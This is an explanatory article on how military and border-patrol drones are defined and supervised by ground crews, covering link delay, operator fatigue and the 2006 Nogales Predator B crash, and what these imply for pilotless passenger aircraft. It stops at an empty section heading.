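# Remotely Piloted and Optionally Piloted Aircraft: How Military and Border-Patrol Drones Are Supervised, and What That Implies for Passenger Flights

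## What remotely piloted, optionally piloted and autonomous aircraft are

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft sits at a console on the ground, sometimes on another continent, and commands the aircraft through a radio or satellite link. The best-known example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven military drone with a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres), which the US Air Force uses for surveillance and air strikes. US Customs and Border Protection flies a closely related model to watch the country's borders. Several companies now want to carry passengers in aircraft that are flown by a computer and supervised by someone on the ground, with nobody on board who can fly.

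Regulators, companies and newspapers use the same words, especially "autonomous", to mean different things. Most of the confusion goes away if one asks who is on board, who can command the flight, and what the computer does between human commands.

### The definitions

An *uncrewed aircraft* has no pilot on board, whether or not it carries passengers. Most official texts still use the older word "unmanned". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying between countries, defines an unmanned aircraft in its *Frequently Used Terms* as any aircraft "intended to be flown without a pilot on board". US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, instead define it as one operated "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft".

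The two definitions nearly always classify an aircraft the same way. They could differ on an aircraft whose passengers can press an emergency button to make it land immediately. Under ICAO's definition, the aircraft is still unmanned because the passenger who presses the button is not a pilot. Under the US definition, one could argue that the button means the aircraft is no longer unmanned.

A *remotely piloted aircraft* is an uncrewed aircraft that a pilot commands from a ground control station. ICAO defines a remote pilot as someone who has duties essential to the flight and "manipulates the flight controls, as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" seems to allow for a pilot who never touches a stick and instead types in a new altitude.

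ICAO defines an *autonomous aircraft* as one that does not permit a human pilot to intervene in the flight, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. The definition comes from its *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017), a planning document for international flights under instrument flight rules, which let aircraft fly in cloud. If an aircraft takes off, navigates and lands by itself, but a person on the ground can order it to turn back, then under this definition it is a remotely piloted aircraft with a lot of automation. Manufacturers still call such aircraft autonomous, and ICAO concedes that its categories sometimes overlap.

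A heavily automated aircraft may have a full crew, a remote pilot or neither, so the amount of computing on board does not determine which kind of aircraft it is.

An *optionally piloted aircraft* can fly with or without a pilot on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the term more strictly. *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017), an order to inspectors that the FAA still lists as active, defines it as a manned aircraft that either the pilot on board or someone elsewhere can control. The pilot in command always stays on board, and only the method of control is optional. If nobody on board can intervene, the same airframe counts as an unmanned aircraft. The FAA has a double designation for aircraft intended to fly both ways, and each conversion between the two configurations requires an entry in the maintenance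 record.

### Four cases

| Aircraft | Who is on board | Who can command the flight | What the computer does between commands | Kind of aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Nobody | A pilot at a ground control station | Holds course and height, or follows a programmed route | Remotely piloted |
| Airliner on autopilot | Pilots, cabin crew and passengers | The pilots on board | Follows the route, height and speed that the pilots have set | Crewed |
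| Automated Cessna Caravan | A safety pilot | The safety pilot, or a pilot on the ground | Flies the planned route | Optionally piloted |
| Two-seat air taxi without cabin controls | Passengers | Staff on the ground, if the design lets them | Flies the whole trip | Uncrewed; remotely piloted or autonomous, depending on what the ground staff can do |

The Reaper is easy to classify as remotely piloted, because that is how people normally fly it. But if the command link fails, the aircraft follows a stored plan, and nobody can command it until the link returns. During that time, it behaves much like an autonomous aircraft.

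An airliner's autopilot may do as much of the flying as a Reaper's, and it can land the aircraft on suitably equipped runways. The airliner is still a crewed aircraft because its two pilots can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. People who argue that pilotless passenger flight is a small step because airliners "already fly themselves" have a fair point about the automation, but they leave out the pilots' ability to take over.

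On 30 September 2026, a Caravan, a single-engine utility aeroplane that the company Joby Aviation had fitted with automated flight equipment, landed in Salt Lake City. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A plane controlled from California just landed in Utah* (2026), its pilot was 700 miles away in Concord, California, while a safety pilot rode along as a passenger. Joby may well have flown the Caravan as an optionally piloted aircraft in the FAA's sense. If so, the safety pilot was legally the pilot in command and had final responsibility for the aircraft, while the pilot in Concord worked the controls.

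Air taxis are hard to classify. Their passengers have no influence on the flight, so they don't count as crew, and the aircraft is uncrewed even when every seat is taken. It is remotely piloted if people on the ground can order it to divert, hold or land, and autonomous in the strict sense if they can only watch. A passenger could not tell which it is from the cabin, and the company's advertising may not make it clear either. A company that advertises both an "autonomous" aircraft and a human who can step in has described two different kinds of aircraft in ICAO's terms. It is more useful to ask exactly what the person on the ground can make the aircraft do than to rely on the label.

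### The parts of the system

A remotely piloted aircraft is part of a system that also includes a ground control station and a command link. ICAO wants regulators to approve all three as one system because each depends on the others. Its first operating standards for international remotely piloted flights, in *Annex 6* (2024), also cover maintenance, remote crews and limits on their duty time.

The ground control station holds the equipment the crew uses to command and monitor the aircraft. It can be anything from a hand-held device to a network of consoles, and it may be in a building, a vehicle, a ship or another aircraft. An operator may use several stations for a long flight, even in different countries, but only one controls the aircraft at any moment. Passing control from one station to another is called a handover.

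The command link carries instructions to the aircraft and information about the aircraft back to the station. ICAO classifies a link as within radio line of sight if the station and the aircraft are in range of each other's transmitters, either directly or through a ground network that is about as fast. All other links, including every satellite link, are beyond radio line of sight. Satellite links reach much further but add a delay. ICAO adopted its first standards for these links in 2021, in *Annex 10 — Aeronautical Telecommunications Volume VI*, and set 26 November 2026 as the date from which they would apply.

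The Reaper uses both arrangements in a single sortie. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, a launch and recovery crew at the forward airfield handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a mission crew in the United States flies the rest by satellite. Most of the people can therefore stay there, and crews routinely hand over control of the aircraft.

A remotely piloted aircraft system has to work with air traffic control, which is run by a separate organization. Controllers keep aircraft apart in controlled airspace, and ICAO expects them to treat a remotely piloted aircraft much like any other, so the remote pilot must be able to talk to them and follow their instructions. Controllers cannot replace a pilot's view from the cockpit. A pilot on board has a duty to look out for other aircraft and avoid them. On an uncrewed aircraft, sensors and software have to do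 this instead, a function called "detect and avoid". In 2017 ICAO did not yet consider remotely piloted aircraft able to do this comparably to a pilot on board.

### Who is the pilot in command

Every definition so far assumes that someone is in command. US regulations define the pilot in command as the person who has "final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight", has been designated before or during the flight, and holds the right ratings. That person does not have to be aboard. ICAO's matching term, remote pilot-in-command, means the remote pilot whom the operator puts in charge. "Operator" here means the organisation that runs the flight, though news reports often use the word for the person at the console.

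Under eCFR's *Remote pilot in command*, a US rule for small drones (those under 55 pounds, or 25 kilograms), the pilot in command is the final authority and must be able to direct the aircraft. A National Academies text on the small-drone rules explains that even on a wholly preprogrammed flight, the pilot has to avoid collisions and give way to other aircraft, and cannot do so without being able to take direct command. The rule does not govern air taxis, but the reasoning seems to apply to them too, because it is hard to see how anybody could meet a pilot's responsibilities for an aircraft that nobody can command.

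US law also has a separate class for "public aircraft", which the armed forces and other government bodies fly for government purposes such as defence and law enforcement. An aircraft loses this status when it flies for a commercial purpose or carries anyone other than crew and a few people with a role in the mission. Reapers on military missions and drones on border patrol therefore qualify, but an air taxi with paying passengers cannot.

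### From target drones to border patrol

The first pilotless aircraft that armed forces flew in large numbers were targets. In the 1930s and 1940s, British and American gunners practised shooting at small radio-controlled aeroplanes. In the 1960s, the US Air Force adapted a jet-powered target drone, the Ryan Firebee, to take photographs over Vietnam and China. The MQ-1 Predator, a slow propeller aircraft built by General Atomics, first flew in 1994. It could circle over one place for most of a day and send back live video, and from 2001 it also carried missiles. Its larger and more powerful successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, first flew in February 2001 and can stay airborne for 27 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. The Air Force declared it operational in October 2007. The service at first called it Predator B, according to Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper*,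 so "Predator" and "Reaper" can refer to the same machine.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept the older name. CBP, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has primary responsibility for securing the country's borders at and between official crossings. Its aviation and boat service, Air and Marine Operations, looks for smuggling and supports the Border Patrol on the ground. According to *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the service's air interdiction agents pilot the aeroplanes, helicopters and drones, and its aviation enforcement agents do airborne police work such as operating the sensors.

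Long borders are the obvious reason to use long-endurance aircraft. The U.S. border with Canada is almost 4,000 miles long, and each Border Patrol station there covers an average of 82 miles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Water Guardian* reported that CBP was already flying Predator Bs over the northern and southern borders, from North Dakota and Arizona, when it received its first Guardian, a maritime surveillance version. Much of the work is watching video. Two analysts at Fort Huachuca in Arizona do this in a windowless converted shipping container, with six screens each, according to palabra's *MQ-9 Predator Drones Hunt Migrants at the Border*.

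### The passenger proposal

The proposal for passenger flights keeps the ground station and the link, but automation flies the whole trip. A person on the ground supervises and steps in if something goes wrong.

The Chinese company EHang is already flying passengers without a pilot in its EH216-S. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) cites a company executive's figure of more than 5,000 such flights in the city of Hefei. In the United States, Wisk has applied to the FAA for a type certificate for its Generation 6 air taxi. In January, *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (Australian Flying, 2026) reported the aircraft's first flight. In July, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Wisk and NASA had simulated one person on the ground supervising three aircraft on routes around San Francisco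 Bay. By comparison, the basic Reaper crew is a pilot and a sensor operator for one aircraft, although Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that one operator can now control up to three.

Much of the thinking about remotely piloted aircraft began with the assumption that nobody is on board. ICAO noted in its 2017 document that safety work can then shift from protecting the occupants to protecting people on the ground and in other aircraft. The document did not cover carrying people, fully autonomous flight, or one pilot controlling several aircraft.

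The FAA drew a similar line in Part 108, its proposed rule for drones that fly at low altitude beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal does not allow these drones to carry people, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

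## How a ground crew monitors and steers a distant aircraft

A Reaper can stay airborne for longer than anyone can usefully watch a screen, so several crews share one flight. One flight in August 2025 is unusually well documented because the aircraft lost its engine and the Air Force investigated. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a pilot and a sensor operator at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota were flying the Reaper in US Central Command's region, which includes most of the Middle East. The aircraft had been airborne for almost 19 hours and was returning to base.

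### One sortie, several crews

In the classic arrangement, a local launch and recovery crew handles take-off and landing, and a mission crew like the one in South Dakota flies the rest. The local crew's direct radio reaches only about 170 miles, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, so that crew hands the aircraft over after take-off and takes it back before landing. Contractors can do the local crew's job. Amentum, which maintains Reapers, also supplies pilots and sensor operators for launch and recovery around the world.

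During a handover, the two crews talk to each other and work through checklists. The receiving crew has to set its levers and switches to match what the aircraft is already doing, because the aircraft responds to that console as soon as control passes.

In the mission crew, the pilot flies the aircraft and the sensor operator points the cameras. If the aircraft fires a missile, the sensor operator also holds the guiding laser on the target. An operations supervisor oversees several crews from another room. People change places during the flight, much as in any control room.

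On the August sortie, the pilot needed the toilet and messaged the operations supervisor, who was also a qualified Reaper pilot. The supervisor came in, listened to a short changeover briefing and took the seat. The engine failed while the first pilot was out. That pilot returned and stayed as a safety observer. A second observer helped with the radio and checked that the crew was following its checklists, and another pilot took over some of the communication with air traffic control. The crew could not restart the engine, so they brought the aircraft down in the desert. Nobody was hurt.

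A ground crew in trouble can call in colleagues from the same building, while a cockpit crew has only the people on board. This advantage depends on having spare pilots on site.

### From stick and throttle to automatic landing

The pilot of a Reaper can command it in four ways, which leave progressively more of the flying to the computer.

With **stick and throttle**, the pilot flies by hand. The command link carries each control movement to a computer on the aircraft, which moves the control surfaces. Even this mode involves a good deal of automation. The throttle lever normally sets a power level, and an electronic controller adjusts the fuel flow and the angle of the propeller blades to deliver it. If the controller detects a fault, it switches to a backup mode in which the lever sets the fuel flow directly, as happened on the August sortie. A separate stall-protection system also cut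 in twice as the aircraft glided down.

With **autopilot holds**, the pilot chooses a height, a speed or a heading, and the aircraft maintains it. To turn, the pilot enters a new heading and the computer banks the aircraft.

With **waypoints**, the pilot gives the aircraft a list of positions, each with a height and speed, and it flies from one to the next. The pilot can edit the list in flight. For much of a surveillance sortie, the aircraft circles over one place in this mode or on the holds while the crew operates the cameras and the radio.

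The fourth mode is **automatic take-off and landing**. *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* (Rio Rosado, 2021) describes it as software that lets the pilot activate a planned procedure and monitor it. The pilot first decides whether the runway, weather and aircraft are fit for the procedure.

A pilot who sees the aircraft drifting off its route can also go back down this list by canceling the waypoints, setting a heading or taking the stick. This kind of takeover works only if the lower mode is available.

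The RQ-4 Global Hawk lacks the lowest mode, and its pilot uses a keyboard and mouse instead of a stick and throttle. Northrop Grumman builds this jet-powered surveillance drone, which has a much longer wingspan than the Reaper and flies far above airliners. It taxis, takes off, follows its route and lands automatically, using a plan that specialists prepare before the flight. The pilot can change the route or order a new height or heading, but cannot correct a bad landing by hand. Most of the skill therefore lies in preparing the plan and noticing early when it no longer fits the situation. The Global Hawk is a closer model for an automated air taxi than the Reaper is.

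### The signal delay

Hand-flying by satellite is difficult because the pilot sees everything late. These links have traditionally used geostationary satellites, which orbit 35,786 kilometres above the equator once a day and so stay over the same spot on the ground. Radio waves take 0.119 seconds to cover that height.

A command travels up to the satellite and down to the aircraft in about 0.24 seconds. The pilot sees the result only after the aircraft's video and instrument readings return by the same route, so the whole loop takes at least 0.48 seconds. This minimum assumes the ground station and the aircraft are both directly below the satellite. If the satellite is close to the horizon for both, the loop takes 0.56 seconds.

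Real links are slower because equipment has to compress, encrypt and decode the signals, which usually travel part of the way through cables on the ground. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the typical delay at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way, or 0.5 to 2.0 seconds for the round trip. The low end of that range leaves almost no time for processing, so most links are presumably somewhat slower.

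The table shows how far an aircraft flies during the delay at 100 knots (51 metres a second), a round figure for a Reaper's speed just before landing.

| Link | Delay there and back | Distance flown at 100 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio, 50 km away, signal travel only | 0.0003 seconds | 2 centimetres |
| Satellite 1,000 km up, signal travel only | 0.013 seconds | 0.7 metres |
| Satellite 8,000 km up, signal travel only | 0.11 seconds | 5.5 metres |
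| Geostationary satellite, signal travel only | 0.48 seconds | 25 metres |
| Typical satellite link, fast end | 0.5 seconds | 26 metres |
| Typical satellite link, slow end | 2.0 seconds | 103 metres |

During landing, height matters much more than distance along the runway, where a few dozen metres rarely make a difference. On a normal approach, at an angle of about three degrees, an aircraft at 100 knots sinks 2.7 metres every second. Just above the ground, the pilot has to raise the nose to soften the touchdown. From a height of five metres, the wheels will hit the runway in under two seconds if nobody intervenes. On the slowest links, the aircraft would be on the ground before the pilot could see the effect of the first pull on the stick.

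The delay also makes pilots overcorrect. Suppose a gust lowers the left wing. The pilot moves the stick to the right, sees no change and moves it further. Then both corrections take effect, the aircraft rolls too far the other way, and the pilot starts again from a picture that is already out of date. At altitude, the pilot can make one small correction and wait to see its effect, but there is no time for that in the last seconds of a landing.

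Thirtyacre measured something similar in a simulator. Twenty-nine fighter pilots each flew 12 dogfights, with six delay settings, including no delay. The pilots rolled past the position they wanted, and with a delay of 0.75 seconds or more they also had trouble controlling their speed. In high-speed fights, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score for their position relative to the opponent by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. That number does not carry over to landings, but even these highly trained pilots made the errors one would expect from a delayed picture.

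The Air Force gives the same reason for its local crews. "The time delay is not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft," a Predator pilot told U.S. Air Forces Central while deployed in Southwest Asia.

### What automatic landing has changed

Automatic landing makes the delay less of a problem because the aircraft makes the quick corrections itself. Its sensors measure height and position, and its computer adjusts the controls immediately. The pilot makes slower decisions, such as whether to continue the approach or climb away and try again, for which a delay of a second or two usually does little harm.

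The Reaper gained automatic take-off and landing fairly late. In January 2018, AIN (2018) reported that crews still took off and landed the MQ-9A, the version in US service, by hand. General Atomics had designed the newer MQ-9B from the outset to do both automatically. In a December 2017 demonstration, a crew in California used only a satellite link to taxi an MQ-9B at an airfield in Arizona, about 300 miles away, and to carry out six automatic take-offs and landings. By September 2018, the Air Force had made its first automatic landing with an MQ-9A (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2018).

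In July 2021, a test crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada taxied a Reaper and took off by satellite link from Creech, 55.6 miles away. Until then, according to Air Combat Command, every landing had needed a specialised crew at the airfield. A Reaper that had to divert could go only where such a crew was waiting. The aerospace society AIAA (2021) reported that the Air Force would begin fitting the function to the rest of its Reapers in spring 2022. It also reported that the crew could inspect an unfamiliar runway through the aircraft's targeting cameras before landing.

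The practice then spread beyond test crews. *MQ-9 Satellite Launch & Recover* (Garden, 2023) records a crew in the United States working with a squadron in Kuwait to launch and recover Reapers there. The Marine Corps later did the same with its own crew and aircraft, according to SatNews (2024). Student crews have since flown entire missions by satellite during an exercise in North Dakota, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite in ACE*. A spokesperson for their wing said that the automatic function still needs a human crew to keep the flight safe.

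The Air Force's report on the August 2025 sortie describes contractors supplying launch and recovery crews worldwide, so local crews are evidently still used alongside the newer arrangement. Somebody also has to refuel, inspect and repair the aircraft wherever it lands, regardless of who is flying it.

Using satellites in lower orbits shortens the delay. In December 2022, General Atomics and the Air National Guard flew a Reaper with a command link through satellites in low Earth orbit. Early tests found a much shorter delay, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023). At those heights, the signal's travel time is very short, and processing accounts for most of the remaining delay. But low satellites cross the sky in minutes, so the link has to keep switching from one to the next. Defense Advancement described an MQ-9B modem that switches between geostationary satellites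 and ones in a medium orbit within seconds. That is quick enough for a surveillance flight but slow for somebody hand-flying a landing.

### What the crew cannot feel

A pilot on board learns a great deal without looking at the instruments. The seat drops in turbulence and presses upwards in a tight turn. The engine's sound changes, a damaged propeller shakes the airframe, and an electrical fault may smell of burning before any warning light comes on. The pilot can also see almost from wingtip to wingtip and notice movement at the edge of vision.

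None of this reaches the ground station. In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006) call the result "sensory isolation", another researcher's term, and note that experts were still debating its consequences.

Displays replace some of the information a pilot would get from being on board. A camera in the nose shows the pilot the view ahead, and the computer overlays speed, height, heading and the angle of the wings. The crew can turn another camera under the aircraft to look elsewhere, but they have to know where to point it. A map shows the aircraft's position. Other screens show engine speed, power, fuel flow and temperatures, and the computer warns the crew when a value goes out of range.

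The ground crew receives sound and vibration as numbers, which somebody has to watch. Turbulence appears as a shaking picture and fluctuating readings. The crew has no substitute for smell, apart from whatever a temperature sensor or fault message happens to pick up. The stick does not get heavier or lighter with the airflow as it does in many small aeroplanes.

When the Reaper's engine failed in August 2025, fuel flow jumped from 163 to 280 pounds an hour, power dropped to zero, engine speed fell from 92.6% to 64%, and the nose dipped. A pilot on board would have heard and felt the failure at once. The crew in South Dakota had to read it from their screens. They promptly began the right checklist, so displays can be good enough for a sudden and total failure. Slow or vague problems seem harder, because ice building up on a wing or a slight new vibration might make an experienced pilot on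 board uneasy long before any single reading looked wrong.

### Boredom and fatigue at the console

All these displays are useful only if somebody is paying attention. Drone crews watch for rare signals for a whole shift, but in laboratory studies that Thompson and colleagues reviewed, people doing this kind of task began to miss signals or respond more slowly after 20 to 35 minutes.

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues had people supervise simulated drones for four hours, during which the system required their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes (Cummings, Mastracchio et al., 2013, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*). Participants were distracted for almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on. According to MIT News' *Driving drones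 can be a drag*, the simulation required human input only 5% of the time, but people kept themselves busy with it for 11%, apparently because they wanted something to do.

Distraction did not always lead to bad results. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower while distracted for almost a third of the session, looking away and back at fairly regular intervals. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. Still, looking up often from a book seems inadequate for supervising an aircraft in trouble. The simulation presented a task at least every half hour, and a short delay lowered the score, whereas an engine may run normally for months and then fail within seconds.

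Alerts could help crew members refocus when their attention drifts. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Cummings (2013) tested this over two four-hour sessions per person, one with periodic alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time. They may not suit people who can concentrate for long periods, so crew members probably shouldn't all get the same alerts.

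Studies of working crews have found fatigue as well as boredom. The Air Force flight surgeon Anthony Tvaryanas led the study that Thompson and colleagues reported. In April and May 2005, the researchers tested 28 people at Nellis who were flying Predator missions over Iraq and Afghanistan: 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff. Each person was tested before and after a shift of about eight and a half hours.

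By the end of a shift, average reaction time had risen by 10.9%, and the slowest tenth of reactions had become 17.8% slower. The number of reactions over half a second did not change significantly. In a mental arithmetic test, people gave 5.1% fewer correct answers a minute. The pilots also flew a 90-second manoeuvre in a Predator simulator, changing height, speed and heading at the same time. Their errors in speed nearly tripled, but their errors in height fell by about 16%. There were too few pilots to draw much from either figure. The slower reactions are more convincing, because they appeared in the group as a whole and fit earlier research.

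In a survey of 28 Predator crew members, 92% of the pilots and 62% of the sensor operators reported moderate or worse boredom. More than half of the 28 met the survey's criteria for a sleep disorder caused by shift work, compared with 7% of a group who flew on airborne radar aircraft. The radar crews are a useful comparison because they also worked hard and were often away from home. However, the Predator unit had been running at a wartime pace for over 1,000 days, so its results may reflect the effects of war as much as those of operating drones.

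The squadron then began rotating pilots between day, evening and night shifts monthly instead of weekly, and gave them three days off after every six days of work. In December 2006, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators to see whether the new schedule had helped, reporting the results in *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (2008). Fatigue was essentially unchanged. Nearly half had daytime sleepiness scores high enough to raise safety concerns, and about 40% reported a moderate or high chance of falling asleep at the console during a boring period.

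The researchers blamed understaffing: the squadron had 6.8 crews for each ground control station, while the Air Force required 12. None of the other schedules they modelled would have done better. The survey was voluntary and online, so tired people may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the result suggests that better scheduling can't make up for having too few crews.

A newer study suggests that the problem persisted after the Predator. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, questioned 72 Reaper pilots and sensor operators, about half of one squadron. The squadron was short-staffed and had lengthened its shifts from eight hours to 12. The share of pilots who felt sleepy rose from 30% before a mission to 48% after it, and the share of sensor operators rose from 16% to 38%.

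The crews also rated their own performance during a shift on a scale from −3 to 3, with zero as their normal level.

| Hours into the shift | Morning shift | Evening shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 12 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

People thought they were at their best after about three hours and below normal by the end of a shift. These are opinions rather than measured errors, and tired people can overrate or underrate themselves. Commanders had also requested the study because they were already worried about this squadron. But the timing of the decline fits Scheiman and colleagues' advice to return to eight-hour shifts and hire more crew.

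Shorter turns at the console would also reduce boredom, but they require more changeovers, and each relief operator needs time to catch up. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which air traffic controllers performed markedly worse for the first five minutes after taking over a position. Another study found that controllers' errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes. Army drone operators said they preferred longer turns because they kept a better grasp of the situation. Several military drones have crashed during or after a change of control. On the August 2025 sortie, the pilot who had to deal with the engine failure had just taken over. Investigators traced the failure to chafed wiring and found no sign that the changeover had contributed, but the case shows that a relief pilot may have little warning before an emergency.

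## How control is taken over in an emergency, and how it fails

When something goes wrong, a remote pilot has to switch from monitoring the aircraft to commanding it. Pushing a lever to take control helps only if the pilot knows what has failed and is sitting at a console that controls the aircraft. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers in partly automated cars, describes a takeover as a process rather than an instant. Drivers who have been doing something else know less about what is around them and respond more slowly. *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation* (Grindley, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from several fields and singles out the change between automated and piloted control as a particular problem for operators of uncrewed aircraft.

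### The steps of a takeover

A remote pilot has to notice the problem, understand it, gain control at the right console, act, and confirm that the action worked.

A remote pilot can be slow to notice a problem because the aircraft sends back little except numbers and pictures. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, quotes a pilot whose throttle had stuck during a climb. The pilot found out only when the aircraft was 300 feet above the altitude where it should have levelled off.

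Remote pilots take longer to understand a problem if several faults set off the same warning. They also have difficulty telling a broken aircraft from a broken display, since a screen may freeze while the aircraft is flying normally.

A pilot in an ordinary cockpit has to do very little to gain control, because the controls are always connected to the aircraft. In a ground control station, the pilot may first have to move to another console and, as in any handover, set its levers to match the aircraft's current settings.

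The action is often quick, but the pilot still has to check that it worked, and a satellite link delays the information needed to do so. Another of Hobbs's pilots commanded an aircraft to circle and saw it turn the wrong way. The pilot overrode it and repeated the command, but the aircraft turned the wrong way again before the pilot managed to redirect it.

### The Nogales crash

On 25 April 2006, a CBP Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot accidentally stopped the engine while dealing with a frozen console. It was the first crash of an uncrewed aircraft investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) summarises recordings from the ground control station, which show when the main events happened to the second.

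CBP owned the aircraft, but employees of its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. The ground control station, at Libby Army Airfield in Sierra Vista, had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally sat at one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could switch control to the camera console. The levers on the camera console therefore had two sets of functions, and one lever, the *condition lever*, caused the crash.

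| Position of the condition lever | Effect when the console controls the aircraft | Effect when the console controls the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

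Before take-off, the pilot's console had failed to connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped the processor cards between the two consoles. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) explains that the technician did not fit a new card because CBP had bought very few spare parts with the system. Both consoles then connected, and the aircraft took off at 18:51, almost two hours late.

At 03:00, the accident pilot took over from a colleague after what he called a normal changeover briefing. Soon afterwards, a screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen readings. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the other console, and the agent left the station. At some point, the pilot also phoned his former instructor on his mobile. The instructor was in a hangar across the airfield's parking area.

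The checklist for switching consoles called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back, and CBP's procedures called for the technician to act as co-pilot and help with the list, but neither happened. The pilot did check that the stability system was on and the ignition was ready, the first two of the checklist's five items. The third was to match the condition lever to its position on the other console. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist or match the controls.

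Control passed to the camera console at 03:32:57. That console's condition lever was still in the middle position, which had been locking the camera's iris but now closed the fuel valve.

Four seconds later, an engine warning appeared on a crowded lower display, with the same tone the station used for every fault. The technician heard the tone and thought they had lost the backup satellite link. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. On his usual console, the engine readings would have turned red on the main display. The camera console did not normally show them there because a camera operator does not need them.

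According to the technician, the pilot then said that the camera console had locked up too. The pilot told investigators that it was hard to tell whether it had. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP explains that the console had not locked up, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly realized that it had stopped.

Instead, they cut the command link on purpose. The technician switched off the transmitter, but each man described cutting the link as his own idea. They expected the aircraft to follow its lost-link plan, climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set course while they tried to regain control. But without engine power it could not climb, and it glided down until the direct radio link could no longer reach it.

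The instructor walked in shortly after the transmitter shut off, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong position. He tried to reconnect from that station and from a mobile one nearby, but the aircraft was already too low. At about 03:50, it hit a rocky slope ten nautical miles (19 kilometres) northwest of Nogales airport and within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

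### Probable cause, and what the NTSB may have missed

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot did not use the checklist, which led to the fuel cut-off, and no instructor was in the ground control station. It issued 22 safety recommendations.

The pilot had 3,571 flight hours, including 519 on the older Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. The Predator A has no condition lever to match when the pilot changes consoles, so flying it could not have taught him to do this. His training record for the Predator B also lacked five required items, including handovers on the ground and in the air. A CBP official who was still in training had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was present in the station. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative responsible for approving pilots turned him down because of the missing training.

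The NTSB listed the repeated console lock-ups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance procedures and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors. A log in the station recorded 16 lock-ups in less than five months, and nobody had found the cause. When the NTSB (2007) announced its findings, its chairman, Mark Rosenker, asked why this had been possible when nobody would tolerate it in a crewed cockpit.

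Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology think the NTSB still concentrated too much on the crew. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, they sort the causes into four levels, from the crew's actions up to the organisations behind them. They say the NTSB missed several causes at the top level: General Atomics had become complacent about certifying pilots, pilots had no simulator for practising emergencies, and it was unclear how the government officials who approved pilots divided the work.

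They also argue that nobody had properly analysed how the aircraft's systems depended on one another. After the engine stopped, the aircraft shut down its backup satellite link to save the battery. This disabled the automatic ignition, which was supposed to restart a failed engine but worked only if that link was on.

That is a serious design flaw, but correcting it would probably not have saved this aircraft. According to the NTSB, the engine could not restart while the condition lever was in the middle position, so someone on the ground would still have had to notice the lever's position.

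The criticism of the NTSB is only partly fair. Carrigan and colleagues took nearly all their facts about the accident from the NTSB's report, which mentions the missing simulator and the irregular approval. In its letter to CBP, the board also criticised the lever's double function and asked for a review of which systems need emergency power. But the probable cause includes only a pilot's mistake and a missing colleague, so someone who read nothing else might conclude that better discipline would solve the problem. Carrigan and colleagues would prefer the station to warn the pilot and block the switch whenever the lever positions don't match, since even well-trained people sometimes skip a step.

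### The engine failure of August 2025

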